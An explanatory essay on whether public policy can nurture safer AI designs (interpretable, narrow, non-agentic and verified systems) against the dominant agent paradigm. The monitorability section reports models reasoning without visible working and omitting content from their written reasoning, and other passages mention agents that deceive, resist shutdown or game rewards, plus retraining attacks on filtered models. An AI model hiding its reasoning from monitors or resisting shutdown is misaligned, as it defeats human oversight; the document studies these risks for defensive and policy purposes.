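# Can public policy foster safer AI designs against the dominant approach?

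## What does it mean to nurture a safer kind of AI?

Developers build nearly all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems of 2026 in the same way. They train a very large neural network on broad data, refine it by trial and error, and release it as a general-purpose assistant or agent. Some researchers expect certain other designs to be easier to understand, easier to confine, or less likely to pursue unintended aims. But these designs attract far less money, and most are less capable.

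Nurturing a safer kind of AI would mean sheltering, buying or otherwise favouring a design with better safety properties until people use it widely. Governments have helped new technologies overtake established ones before, most famously in electricity, where wind and solar power grew with public support. Whether a similar effort could work for AI depends first on what the safer design would have to replace.

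### The dominant approach

A neural network is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers have the network repeatedly predict the next fragment in an enormous collection of text and other data. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the predictions better. This simple exercise produces broad competence because predicting well across law, chemistry and small talk requires a good deal of information about all of them.

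A pretrained network only continues text. Reinforcement learning, the second stage, trains it to answer questions and complete tasks. The model attempts a task many times, and a human rater, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, scores each attempt. Training then makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Finally, developers connect the model to tools such as a web browser or a programming environment and run it in a loop. The model proposes an action, the tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as new input until the task is done. A system that runs this way is called an agent.

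By late 2026 such agents do valuable work in software and science. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) lists this among the year's main developments, along with AI that helps build AI and escalating cyber risks.

The worries about this approach come from how it works. Nobody writes the rules that turn inputs into outputs, so developers learn what a model does largely by testing it, and tests cover only the situations someone thought to include. A single model can do thousands of tasks, including some that its developers would prefer it couldn't do. Because reinforcement learning rewards results, it can reinforce ways of getting a high score that the developers never wanted.

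### Paradigms, and what a safer one might offer

Engineers who share a method also tend to share tools and an idea of progress. The economist Giovanni Dosi gave this observation its standard form in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982), which calls such a shared way of building a technology a technological paradigm. Dosi argued that paradigms emerge from the interaction of technical and economic forces. He rejected two simpler accounts of technical change, one in which market demand determines which technology is chosen from a range of options and another in which science produces inventions regardless of economic conditions.

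In a later restatement, *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development*, Cimoli and Dosi (1995) describe a paradigm as a body of knowledge (much of it unwritten), a shared view among practitioners of how to improve things, and a basic model of the thing being improved. In their example, the aeroplane, designers improve a few familiar dimensions, such as speed, range and take-off weight, and the resulting path, or trajectory, stays fairly regular even when prices change. The dominant approach to AI fits the description well. Its basic model is the large pretrained network, which practitioners try to improve with more computation, data and reinforcement learning, and they measure progress by scores on tests of general ability.

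Cimoli and Dosi claim that learning is local, meaning that firms look for new techniques close to the ones they already use. A firm may fail to adopt a better technique simply "because it does not know how to do it". If that is right, a modest tax on the dominant approach would mostly produce a slightly different version of it. But Cimoli and Dosi also expect lasting shocks to prices or demand to have irreversible effects on which paradigm spreads, provided that an alternative exists. A government would therefore need both a working alternative and lasting pressure on prices or demand.

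The rival could be safer in several ways. It might be interpretable, meaning that a person can follow its actual steps from input to output, as with a points table for scoring loan applications. It might be narrow, able to do only one task or a small family of tasks. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins, for example, cannot write a phishing email. It might be a non-agentic predictor, which pursues no goals; its developers train it to estimate what is true or likely, not to bring about outcomes. Or it might be formally verified, meaning that a computer-checked proof shows that it meets a written specification.

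A system can have one of these properties without the others. A narrow system can be entirely opaque, and a verified controller can still pursue a goal. Not all of the properties require abandoning neural networks, since the best protein predictors are neural networks. The candidate designs tend to share a performance penalty, meaning the capability, money or speed a user gives up by choosing the safer design. If there were no penalty, a safer design would have a fair chance of spreading without help.

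### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

The case for public help rests on an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) set out in *Existential Risks*. He started from the premise that people will probably develop any feasible technology with large commercial potential, whatever the law says, especially if it needs no rare materials or large factories. Imperfect regulation may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal with a machine that copies itself in the wild. People can still influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others, and called this differential technological development. In biotechnology, it would mean getting vaccines and sensors ready before biological weapons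 spread.

Twenty years later Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, carried the idea from the study of human extinction into ordinary innovation policy. Their model was climate policy, where the advance of low-emission technology had shown that relative timing can curb a harm. In a post about the paper, *Differential technology development: preprint on the concept*, they sorted risk-reducing technologies into three kinds:

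- Safety technologies modify the risky technology, as carbon capture does to a coal-fired power station.
- Defensive technologies reduce the damage without modifying the risky technology. One of the co-authors, Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, a separate chapter, gives the seat belt as an example (though one could argue that a belt does modify the car).
- Substitute technologies bring similar benefits with less risk, as when clean energy takes the place of fossil fuels.

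Most work on AI risk belongs to the first kind. Sandberg applies the scheme to AI and recommends accelerating alignment research, which tries to make powerful systems well motivated. That would make the dominant approach safer without replacing it. Tools that patch security holes before attackers can use AI to exploit them would be defensive. A different kind of AI that does the same work with less danger is a substitute, and a policy of nurturing safer designs is mainly about substitutes.

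Sandberg also argues that limits on what a system may do suit only certain applications, and not many of the most valuable ones, such as self-driving vehicles and open-ended question answering. This is a serious objection, since a safer design can't replace a system if it can't do the same job, but it applies more to some uses than others. A bank that scores loans doesn't need a system that can also write poetry and run a web browser, so an interpretable model may do everything it requires. The objection is hardest to answer where customers are paying for generality itself.

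A different objection, which applies to the whole category, is that well-informed people often disagree about which technologies reduce risk, as the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) points out in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*. For example, many analysts of the Reagan-era missile shield proposal thought it would make an American first strike more likely, even though a shield looks defensive. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed superintelligence among the technologies to pursue early, arguing that it would help against other dangers, and Nielsen suspects few people would now agree.

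The same doubt applies to safer AI. A very good non-agentic predictor could become the core of an agent if someone ran it in a loop with tools. Sandberg concedes that such judgements are least reliable for general-purpose technologies. He thinks they are easier when the risk follows from a defining feature of the technology. This favours designs whose safety comes from an equally obvious feature, such as being unable to do more than one task.

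The dominant approach to AI is already in wide use, which complicates any plan to develop safer technologies first. The first version of *Differential technology development* (2022) claimed that the strategy can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology. The revised abstract of December 2023 omits that claim and presents the strategy more modestly, as one lens among others. Clean energy is some evidence for the original claim, because solar panels began to displace coal long after coal had spread across the world, though they had to enter a market that other energy sources already supplied.

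### Niche, regime and landscape

Scholars of sustainability transitions, who study how societies move from one technology to another, analyse such a market at three levels. *Understanding Sustainability Transitions*, a textbook by Wesche and Hendriks (2026), illustrates them with German electricity. In the 1980s wind turbines were expensive and worked poorly, and mostly outsiders put them up, including farmers, environmentally minded citizens and opponents of nuclear power. Their enthusiasm and some public research money formed a niche, a setting that shields a new technology from ordinary competition while it improves. The niche faced a regime made up of the coal and nuclear stations and the firms, skills, rules, infrastructure and habits that supported them. The landscape consists of outside developments that affect both, such as the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima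 in 2011. After Fukushima, the German government returned to phasing out nuclear power. A transition happens when developments at the three levels reinforce one another. In 1994 Angela Merkel, then environment minister, thought it unlikely that renewables would ever supply more than 4 per cent of German electricity, but by 2022 they supplied 44.6 per cent.

The dominant approach to AI is at the centre of its own regime, which includes specialised chips and data centres, engineers who know how to train large networks, tests that rank models by general ability, and customers who have arranged their work around a single assistant. Rivalry between states is part of the regime's landscape, as a grave accident would be. The regime is young, but the forces that Wesche and Hendriks say entrench any regime are all easy to find in AI: sunk investment, economies of scale, performance improved by years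 of practice, routines, and lobbying.

### Three policies that are easy to confuse

Suppose a government worries about general-purpose agents running parts of the electricity grid. Under a policy of replacement, it could pay for the development of a formally verified controller and then have the grid operator buy it. Under a policy of safeguards, it could let the agents stay, on condition that the supplier tests them, monitors them and leaves certain switches to a human. Under a policy of restriction, it could forbid general-purpose agents to control the grid.

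Safeguards, restriction and replacement can support one another, but they succeed under different conditions. Safeguards succeed if the dominant approach continues but does less harm. If they work very well, the case for a substitute weakens, so anyone who wants replacement must believe either that safeguards will fall short or that relying on them alone is imprudent. Restriction succeeds if people use the dominant approach less, whatever they use instead. The grid operator might return to older software, or buy a slightly altered agent that falls just outside the rule. Only replacement requires the safer design to exist and do the job.

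People who favour differential development disagree about how much restrictions can achieve. Bostrom stressed that bans don't stop everyone. Nielsen finds this too dismissive, since people have good reason to fit locks even though a lock won't stop a determined burglar. Sandberg's survey of past bans falls between the two. No ban was completely effective, but bans worked better where the technology needed large, costly and visible facilities, where few people wanted it, or where a single authority made and enforced the decision. AI partly meets the first condition, because training the largest models takes enormous data centres, but it doesn't meet the second at all, because many people want it.

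### What would count as success

A policy of replacement succeeds if a safer design comes into wide use and would not have done so without the policy. Wesche and Hendriks divide a transition into four phases, in which a technology emerges in niches, gains a foothold in small markets, competes in the mainstream, and finally becomes the new normal. Success in this sense begins in the third phase. A programme that ends with good papers and a working prototype may have been worth funding, but it has not changed which kind of AI people use. A safer design that took over only medical diagnosis or industrial control would still count as a success within that field.

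Wide use of a safer technology also has to displace the riskier one. As renewables grew in Germany, both coal and nuclear power declined. Nuclear power emits hardly any carbon, so replacing it did little for the climate. Similarly, an interpretable model that replaces a spreadsheet does not reduce the danger from general-purpose agents.

The hardest part is establishing what would have happened without the policy. A design may spread because its costs fell for reasons unrelated to the subsidy, or because an accident turned buyers against the incumbent, and a government will be tempted to take the credit in either case. A design can also become less safe as it spreads. If the maker of a narrow system keeps adding tasks until it can compete with the general assistants, public money has paid for another general assistant.

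## How do interpretable and narrow AI systems work, and what do they give up?

Banks, hospitals and laboratories used interpretable models and narrow systems long before general-purpose agents existed. How much a user gives up by choosing one depends mostly on the data. The loss is small for a table of patient records and much larger for open-ended language.

### Models that a person can read

A scoring table is about the simplest interpretable model there is. Suppose a bank wants to estimate the chance that a borrower will default. With invented values, its table might look like this:

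| Fact about the borrower | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed a payment in the past year | +3 |
| Debts above 40 per cent of income | +2 |
| Less than a year in current job | +1 |
| Customer for more than five years | −2 |

The bank adds the points to get a score, $s$, and converts it into a probability of default with the formula $p = 1/(1 + e^{-(s-4)})$. A customer with a missed payment, high debts and a long history with the bank scores 3 + 2 − 2 = 3, which gives a 27 per cent chance of default. Without the missed payment, the score would be 0 and the chance about 2 per cent. The customer can check the sum by hand and see how much the missed payment raised the score.

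Points suit yes-or-no facts, but something like age needs a curve. A generalised additive model has one curve for each feature:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$$

The features $x_1$ to $x_p$ might include a patient's age and heart rate. $E[y]$ is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no outcome is its probability. An algorithm learns the constant $\beta_0$ and the curves $f$ from past cases, and the function $g$ puts the probability on a scale where the contributions add up. In the bank's table, $g$ is the logarithm of the odds, $\beta_0$ is −4, and each $f$ takes only two values. Because each curve depends on a single feature, a person can plot the curve for age and see how the estimated risk changes with it, whatever the values of the other features.

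Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, built a model of this kind to predict which pneumonia patients would die. They also allowed terms that depend on two features, such as age and cancer, and a person can view each of these terms as a heat map. The algorithm kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, and the whole model has 56 graphs. In one of them, asthma lowers the predicted risk of death.

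A research project in the mid-1990s had found the same link between asthma and survival. Asthmatic patients with pneumonia did well because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used a model with this pattern to decide whom to treat at home would have sent away patients who needed that care. The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had almost certainly learned the pattern too. The researchers knew how to correct for asthma, but they rejected the networks because nobody could tell what similar patterns they had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also receive more aggressive care and so appear to be at lower risk. With the additive model, an expert can set the asthma term to zero and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

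The graphs also appeared to show that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the risk, but Caruana and colleagues could only suspect the same explanation. Recognising an error in a graph takes medical knowledge, and an error that looked plausible would probably go unnoticed.

### How much accuracy does readability cost?

Caruana and colleagues compared models by a measure called AUC. It is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome, such as death, than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. They tested two tasks, predicting death from pneumonia and predicting readmission to hospital within 30 days:

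| Model | Readable? | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The best readable model won one comparison and practically tied the other, but these were only two medical tasks from 2015, too few to represent the field. On the same pneumonia data, the neural networks of the 1990s had scored about 0.02 above logistic regression, roughly level with the additive model with pairs. On another pneumonia dataset, though, a neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77, so a very simple readable model can score much lower.

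In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, at least for structured data with meaningful features, roughly the kind that fits in a well-designed table. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, different algorithms performed within 1 per cent of one another on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find mistakes in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and the predictions improved significantly once the team dealt with these.

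Rudin mainly criticizes the practice of training an opaque model and then fitting a second, simpler model to explain it. A simpler model that always matched the original could replace it, but one that sometimes differs gives some wrong explanations, and the user can't tell which. Even a close match can mislead. Many US courts use a proprietary system called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS relied on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not rely on race, because race is correlated with age and criminal history, which most such systems use.

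The argument for interpretable models is most convincing where they perform as well as opaque ones, as appears to be the case with COMPAS, a proprietary tool that courts use to predict rearrest. A model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, was as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. With that many inputs, more than half of completed forms will contain an error if clerks mistype 1 per cent of the entries. Courts still kept moving towards proprietary systems. Rudin's explanation is that a company can charge for each prediction from a secret formula, but can hardly charge for three rules that anyone can copy. Rudin sees no way round this except policy, such as a legal duty to explain decisions. The case suggests that a safer design can fail to spread even when it performs about as well as the alternative.

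### Language and images

A single pixel or letter means almost nothing, so a separate curve for each would be useless. Rudin concedes that deep neural networks brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define in that field, though some forms of it need not reduce accuracy.

One way to make such networks more readable is a concept bottleneck model. The first part of the network turns the input $x$, say an X-ray of a knee, into scores $c$ for concepts that people have named, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint. The second part predicts the answer $y$, perhaps the severity of arthritis, from those scores alone, often by a weighted sum:

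$$x \rightarrow c \rightarrow y$$

Training requires labels for the concepts as well as the final answers, and it penalises mistakes in both. If the model detects a bone spur and a doctor disagrees, the doctor can change that score and get a new prediction. The step from pixels to concepts is still opaque. Any fixed list of concepts is also incomplete, so versions that generate text or images add an unlabelled channel for whatever the list omits.

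The company Guide Labs has built Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on this principle. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe labelling more than a trillion tokens (fragments of text) with some 33,000 concepts. A concept layer just before the output makes each prediction an exact sum of contributions. An operator can change the text by turning one concept down, without retraining the model.

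Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models whose developers had used 2 to 16 times more computation. Because Steerling used less computation, this gap doesn't isolate the effect of its concept layer. A better test compared smaller models with and without the layer at several levels of computation. The layer reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. The layer also takes up a smaller share of a large model. In *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), one way of adding concepts more than doubled the size of a language model with 4 million parameters, whereas Steerling's concept layer accounts for only 4 per cent of its parameters.

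In an online forum thread about the release of *Steerling-8B*, a commenter objected that training a model to match labelled concepts might make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its decisions. The exact sum partly addresses this objection, because changing a concept's score does change the output. It is less certain that the labels fit. Steerling-8B scored 3.77 on a scale of 1 to 5 for how well the concepts matched related words. A bigger limitation is that the concept scores are still computed by an ordinary neural network, which is no easier to interpret than any other.

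Researchers at OpenAI tried to make the inside of the network readable as well. In an ordinary network, nearly every connection has a non-zero weight, and a neuron may take part in many unrelated computations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, while forcing most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was non-zero. For each of 20 simple tasks in the programming language Python, they then removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance on the task. The remaining part, called a circuit, was about 16 times smaller than the circuit in an ordinary model of similar ability.

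Some of the circuits are small enough to describe in a sentence. One model matched a closing quotation mark to the opening one, single or double, using a neuron that detects the opening mark, another that registers its type, and an attention head that copies the type to the point where the text ends. A different circuit tracked nested brackets by averaging over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close the wrong number of brackets, and it did. This correct prediction is good evidence that they had understood the mechanism. Long lists also caused the error in ordinary models of similar ability.

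Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than ordinary models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters. They think such models are unlikely to match the leading systems. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, which isn't true of ordinary models, but this doesn't reduce the computation required. So far, language models designed to be interpretable throughout are far too expensive for commercial use, and the affordable ones are interpretable only in the final step.

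### Reading ordinary models after training

The alternative is to keep the ordinary model and try to interpret its internal activity. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents this activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally each feature corresponds to something recognisable, and researchers can then trace how one feature influences another. The method is attractive because it applies to models that people already use and doesn't require them to give up anything.

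The results are partial. Gao and colleagues report that one method could explain behaviour only with circuits of thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections. A later method gave usable diagrams for commercial models across a range of behaviours, but it did not fully explain what determines which information the attention heads copy, and it needed a new analysis for every prompt. Madsen and colleagues add that finding a piece of information inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it.

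Rudin's objection to after-the-fact explanation applies only partly to autoencoders. An autoencoder works on the network's actual internal activity, whereas the explanations Rudin criticised mostly imitated a model's outputs. But an autoencoder still simplifies that activity and may leave out something important.

The two routes can also be combined. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with translators between them. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had been used, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. They did this only with a small model and simple tasks, and they call the results preliminary. If interpreting ordinary models ever works well, it will count as a safeguard for those models rather than a substitute for them.

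### Reasoning in readable text

Some of the transparency of current systems comes from a design choice within the dominant approach. Many models write out intermediate steps in ordinary language, known as a chain of thought, before answering. A person or a second AI model can check these steps for signs of planned misbehaviour. Developers do not have to build models this way, since a network can also do intermediate work in its internal numbers, which people cannot read directly. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, described readable reasoning as a new but fragile opportunity and urged developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

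Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, published in December by the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they have difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words.

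The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that would require long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Awareness among developers has not been enough to stop it. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 warning. The warning also recommended that developers evaluate and report how far their models can be monitored, and under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers file such reports with the EU's AI Office.

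### Narrow systems

A narrow system can be safer without being interpretable. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold estimates the positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence and rates its confidence in each part of the structure. A structure might help someone design a toxin, so narrow systems aren't automatically harmless, but the possible harms are few enough for a regulator to review.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed building advanced AI out of many bounded systems. Each would provide a service, such as translating a text, designing a component or checking another design, with a fixed task and limited time and resources. People would combine the services as needed. Drexler argued that a large enough collection could do anything a general agent could do, including the research needed to create further services, without a single system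 pursuing broad goals over a long period. This separates general capability from general agents, which people often treat as the same thing. It is less clear who would combine the services, since people are slow and an automated coordinator with broad responsibilities would look much like an agent.

Developers can also limit what a model knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts about biology that could be used in weapons from their training data, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. Their filter searched each document for suspicious terms. In one version, a small classifier then reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. The strictest version discarded 8 to 9 per cent of documents, and filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

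The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subject, and O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after ordinary training. This durability matters most for models that anyone can download and modify, because nobody can recall the copies.

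Filtering leaves a large gap in protection, because a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies, for instance through a search tool. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied documents. A much more capable model might also work out some of the missing knowledge, but the experiment couldn't test this because its models were weak by the standards of the time. A filtered language model is also still a general system that lacks knowledge of one subject.

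### Do users turn tools into agents?

Users may turn bounded tools into agents. The essayist Gwern Branwen made the best-known version of this objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), where he gives two reasons to expect agents to outcompete tools. First, a tool that only gives advice has to wait for a person to read the advice and act, so a competitor who lets the system act directly will be faster and cheaper. Second, he argues that a system that can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem will often become better even at pure prediction.

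Drexler replies that a firm can automate a task without building an open-ended agent. For a delivery company, a route planner connected to a dispatch system may work better than a machine that makes its own plans. Another reply is that some tools are harder to turn into agents than others. Running AlphaFold in a loop only produces more protein structures, whereas a language model can write plans and computer code, so a few lines of software can make it an agent. Building a system for a narrow task therefore guards against this conversion much better than promising to use a general model only for advice.

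The market has mostly gone the way Branwen expected. Developers turned general language models into agents as soon as the results were good enough to sell. These agents call on many specialised services, somewhat as Drexler imagined, but a general model coordinates them.

General models have also overtaken specialised ones in several fields. In 2024 Google DeepMind needed two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later a version of its general model, Gemini, reached gold. In medicine, Nori, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) that OpenAI's GPT-4, with careful prompting and no extra medical training, beat Google's medically trained Med-PaLM 2 on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In both fields,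 most of the relevant knowledge is in words and symbols, which general models learn from in large quantities.

The case for specialised systems is stronger where the knowledge is in other kinds of data. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had measured over decades and from databases of related protein sequences, and the additive models learned from patient records. But a general agent can run AlphaFold as a tool. A laboratory that works this way uses more of both systems, and the narrow one makes the general agent more useful but does not replace it.

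## Could non-agentic or mathematically verified AI be safer by design?

Interpretable models and narrow systems are already in everyday use. Two more ambitious designs, a general system that predicts and explains without pursuing goals and a system mathematically proven to stay within set limits, exist mostly as plans. The leading AI companies have published little on either. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI released between January 2022 and July 2024. They found only two about building AI that is safe by design, and expected slow progress unless governments, charities or universities stepped in.

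### Scientist AI

The most detailed plan for a non-agentic system is Scientist AI, from a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trace the worst dangers to systems that combine great ability with the pursuit of goals. Such a system may deceive people or resist being switched off because doing so helps with almost any goal. A Scientist AI would be just as capable but would not pursue goals. It would form theories that explain its data, use them to answer questions with probabilities, and take no actions of its own.

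Non-agentic AI has three proposed uses: helping scientists with research, checking the actions of AI agents, and helping to build more capable AI safely. It would substitute for agents only in the research role. As a check on agents, it would add a safeguard, but the dominant approach would continue.

The 2025 proposal has no equations. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, supply them. The central component, the Predictor, takes a statement $y$ and a context $x$ and returns a probability, $Q(y \mid x)$. Training pushes this number towards

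$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

where $P_0$ is the prior, a broad set of starting probabilities that favours simple explanations, and $D_n$ is a fixed dataset of $n$ records. $P_n$, the posterior, is what a perfect reasoner would believe after seeing the records. Nobody can compute it exactly for interesting questions, so a neural network approximates it. For harder questions a component called the Explainer suggests intermediate statements, much as a scientist suggests a mechanism. The Predictor gives each one a probability and averages over them, which also leaves a line of reasoning that a person can read.

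Because the network's target is a single fixed answer, more computing power should bring the network closer to it. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect Scientist AI to become safer as it grows. In experiments they cite, by contrast, larger training runs made current systems more prone to deception.

### Text as evidence about what people say

An ordinary language model learns to continue text, and so to imitate the people who wrote it, including those who were lying or fighting for survival. Scientist AI would learn from labelled text. A record counts as a factual observation only if it is a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven statement. Almost everything else is labelled a "communication act", a record that a particular source said something at a particular time.

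Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that declares its product safe. The record contains only the fact that the company declared this, which is true even if the product is dangerous. The Predictor must explain why the company said it. Training requires it to consider "the product is safe" as one possible cause, and it may also consider that the company wanted to sell the product. Users can later ask whether the product is safe, which is a different question from what the company would say. The Predictor likewise treats a goal expressed in a text as something to explain and has no reason to adopt it.

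Outside mathematics and science, nearly all text would carry the second label, so the Predictor would have few confirmed answers to factual questions about subjects such as politics. Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn the facts anyway, because one fact can explain what many people say in many languages, but they treat this as an assumption that needs testing. The assumption seems weakest where a whole profession shares a mistake, because the simplest explanation for unanimous testimony is often that it is true.

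### Training without a reward for consequences

A Predictor that forecasts bank failures could make its own forecasts come true, because a published forecast of failure may start a run on the bank. If developers kept whichever version of the Predictor had the best record after release, they might end up selecting the version that caused the most runs.

Under Scientist AI's training rules, the training score, the updates to the network and the choice of which saved version to keep may not depend on what the Predictor's answers cause. The Predictor learns from a dataset fixed in advance. If a forecast does cause a run, the run can enter only a later dataset, where it is treated like any other event. In the proposal, such a Predictor is called disinterested because nothing in its training gives it a stake in the outcome.

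A disinterested Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. Before releasing a forecast $q$, the surrounding software looks for a value that would remain correct once published:

$$q = Q(y \mid x, \operatorname{do}(\tilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q))$$

The $\operatorname{do}$ term means "suppose that we release $q$". For the bank, two values of $q$ might stay accurate once released. A forecast of 5 per cent would calm depositors, and one of 90 per cent would frighten them. Choosing between the two affects the world, so the plan gives that choice to software separate from the Predictor, whose rules people write down and audit.

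### A guardrail on agents

The same software, called a scaffold, can make plans and propose actions, using the Predictor to check them. In Lu and Bengio's example, an agent proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or open a new security hole, and the scaffold compares the estimates with limits people have set.

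For the formal version, designers choose a harmful event $H$. The guardrail compares its probability if the system releases an answer with its probability if the system withholds it:

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{withhold})$$

Here $\operatorname{logit} p = \ln(p/(1-p))$, the logarithm of the odds. If $\Delta$ reaches a threshold $\alpha$, the system withholds the answer. For example, if releasing it would raise the chance of harm from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, $\Delta$ is about 0.69, and a guardrail with $\alpha = 0.5$ would block the answer.

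This works only where withholding is safer. Leaving a server unpatched can be more dangerous than patching it badly, and Bengio and colleagues accept that such cases need separate analysis. They set another limit, $A_{\text{safe}}$, on the extra risk from the whole deployment because many small risks can add up.

### The safety bound

A trained Predictor is only an approximation, and its errors might happen to be the dangerous kind. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it, even behind its guardrail, would raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than $A_{\text{safe}}$. They group all possible Predictors into bands according to their training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. Their theorem states that at any step $t$ of training,

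$$\Pr(\text{the Predictor at step } t \text{ is dangerous}) \leq C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any one band before training, when the networks' parameters are random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous Predictors within a band. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ were one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

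The proof is short. In every band, the dangerous share during training is at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$, so the average across bands can't be larger. The hard part is showing that $C_{\text{bad}}$ and $R_{\text{shell}}$ are small, and nobody can compute either of them directly.

The case for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In one illustration, the Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot and has to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users to do severe damage. If 1 per cent of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. The paper gives this figure only for a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But if the errors aren't independent, a single mistaken belief, such as that gradual encouragement is harmless, could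 cause all 10,000, and the share might be closer to 1 per cent. The paper's appendix acknowledges that the estimate can break down if the training loss hardly penalises harmful errors.

The argument for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ is that training never rewards consequences, so it does not directly select for dangerous Predictors. It could still favour them by accident if some feature that improves accuracy is also correlated with danger. Testers can refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare by finding many of them, but failing to find any is only weak evidence for the claim.

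The wider argument also assumes that nobody has rigged the prior or the data, and that a perfect reasoner behind the same guardrail would be safe enough. "Safe" here means safe according to the posterior, so the guarantee doesn't cover hazards that aren't evident from the data. It also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or interactions between several Predictors.

### What exists so far

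The 2026 paper does not report a trained Predictor. It sets out what the labelling process must achieve but does not give a finished algorithm for it, and Lu and Bengio describe Scientist AI as a set of "design requirements". The work's backers include LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, and public agencies such as Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

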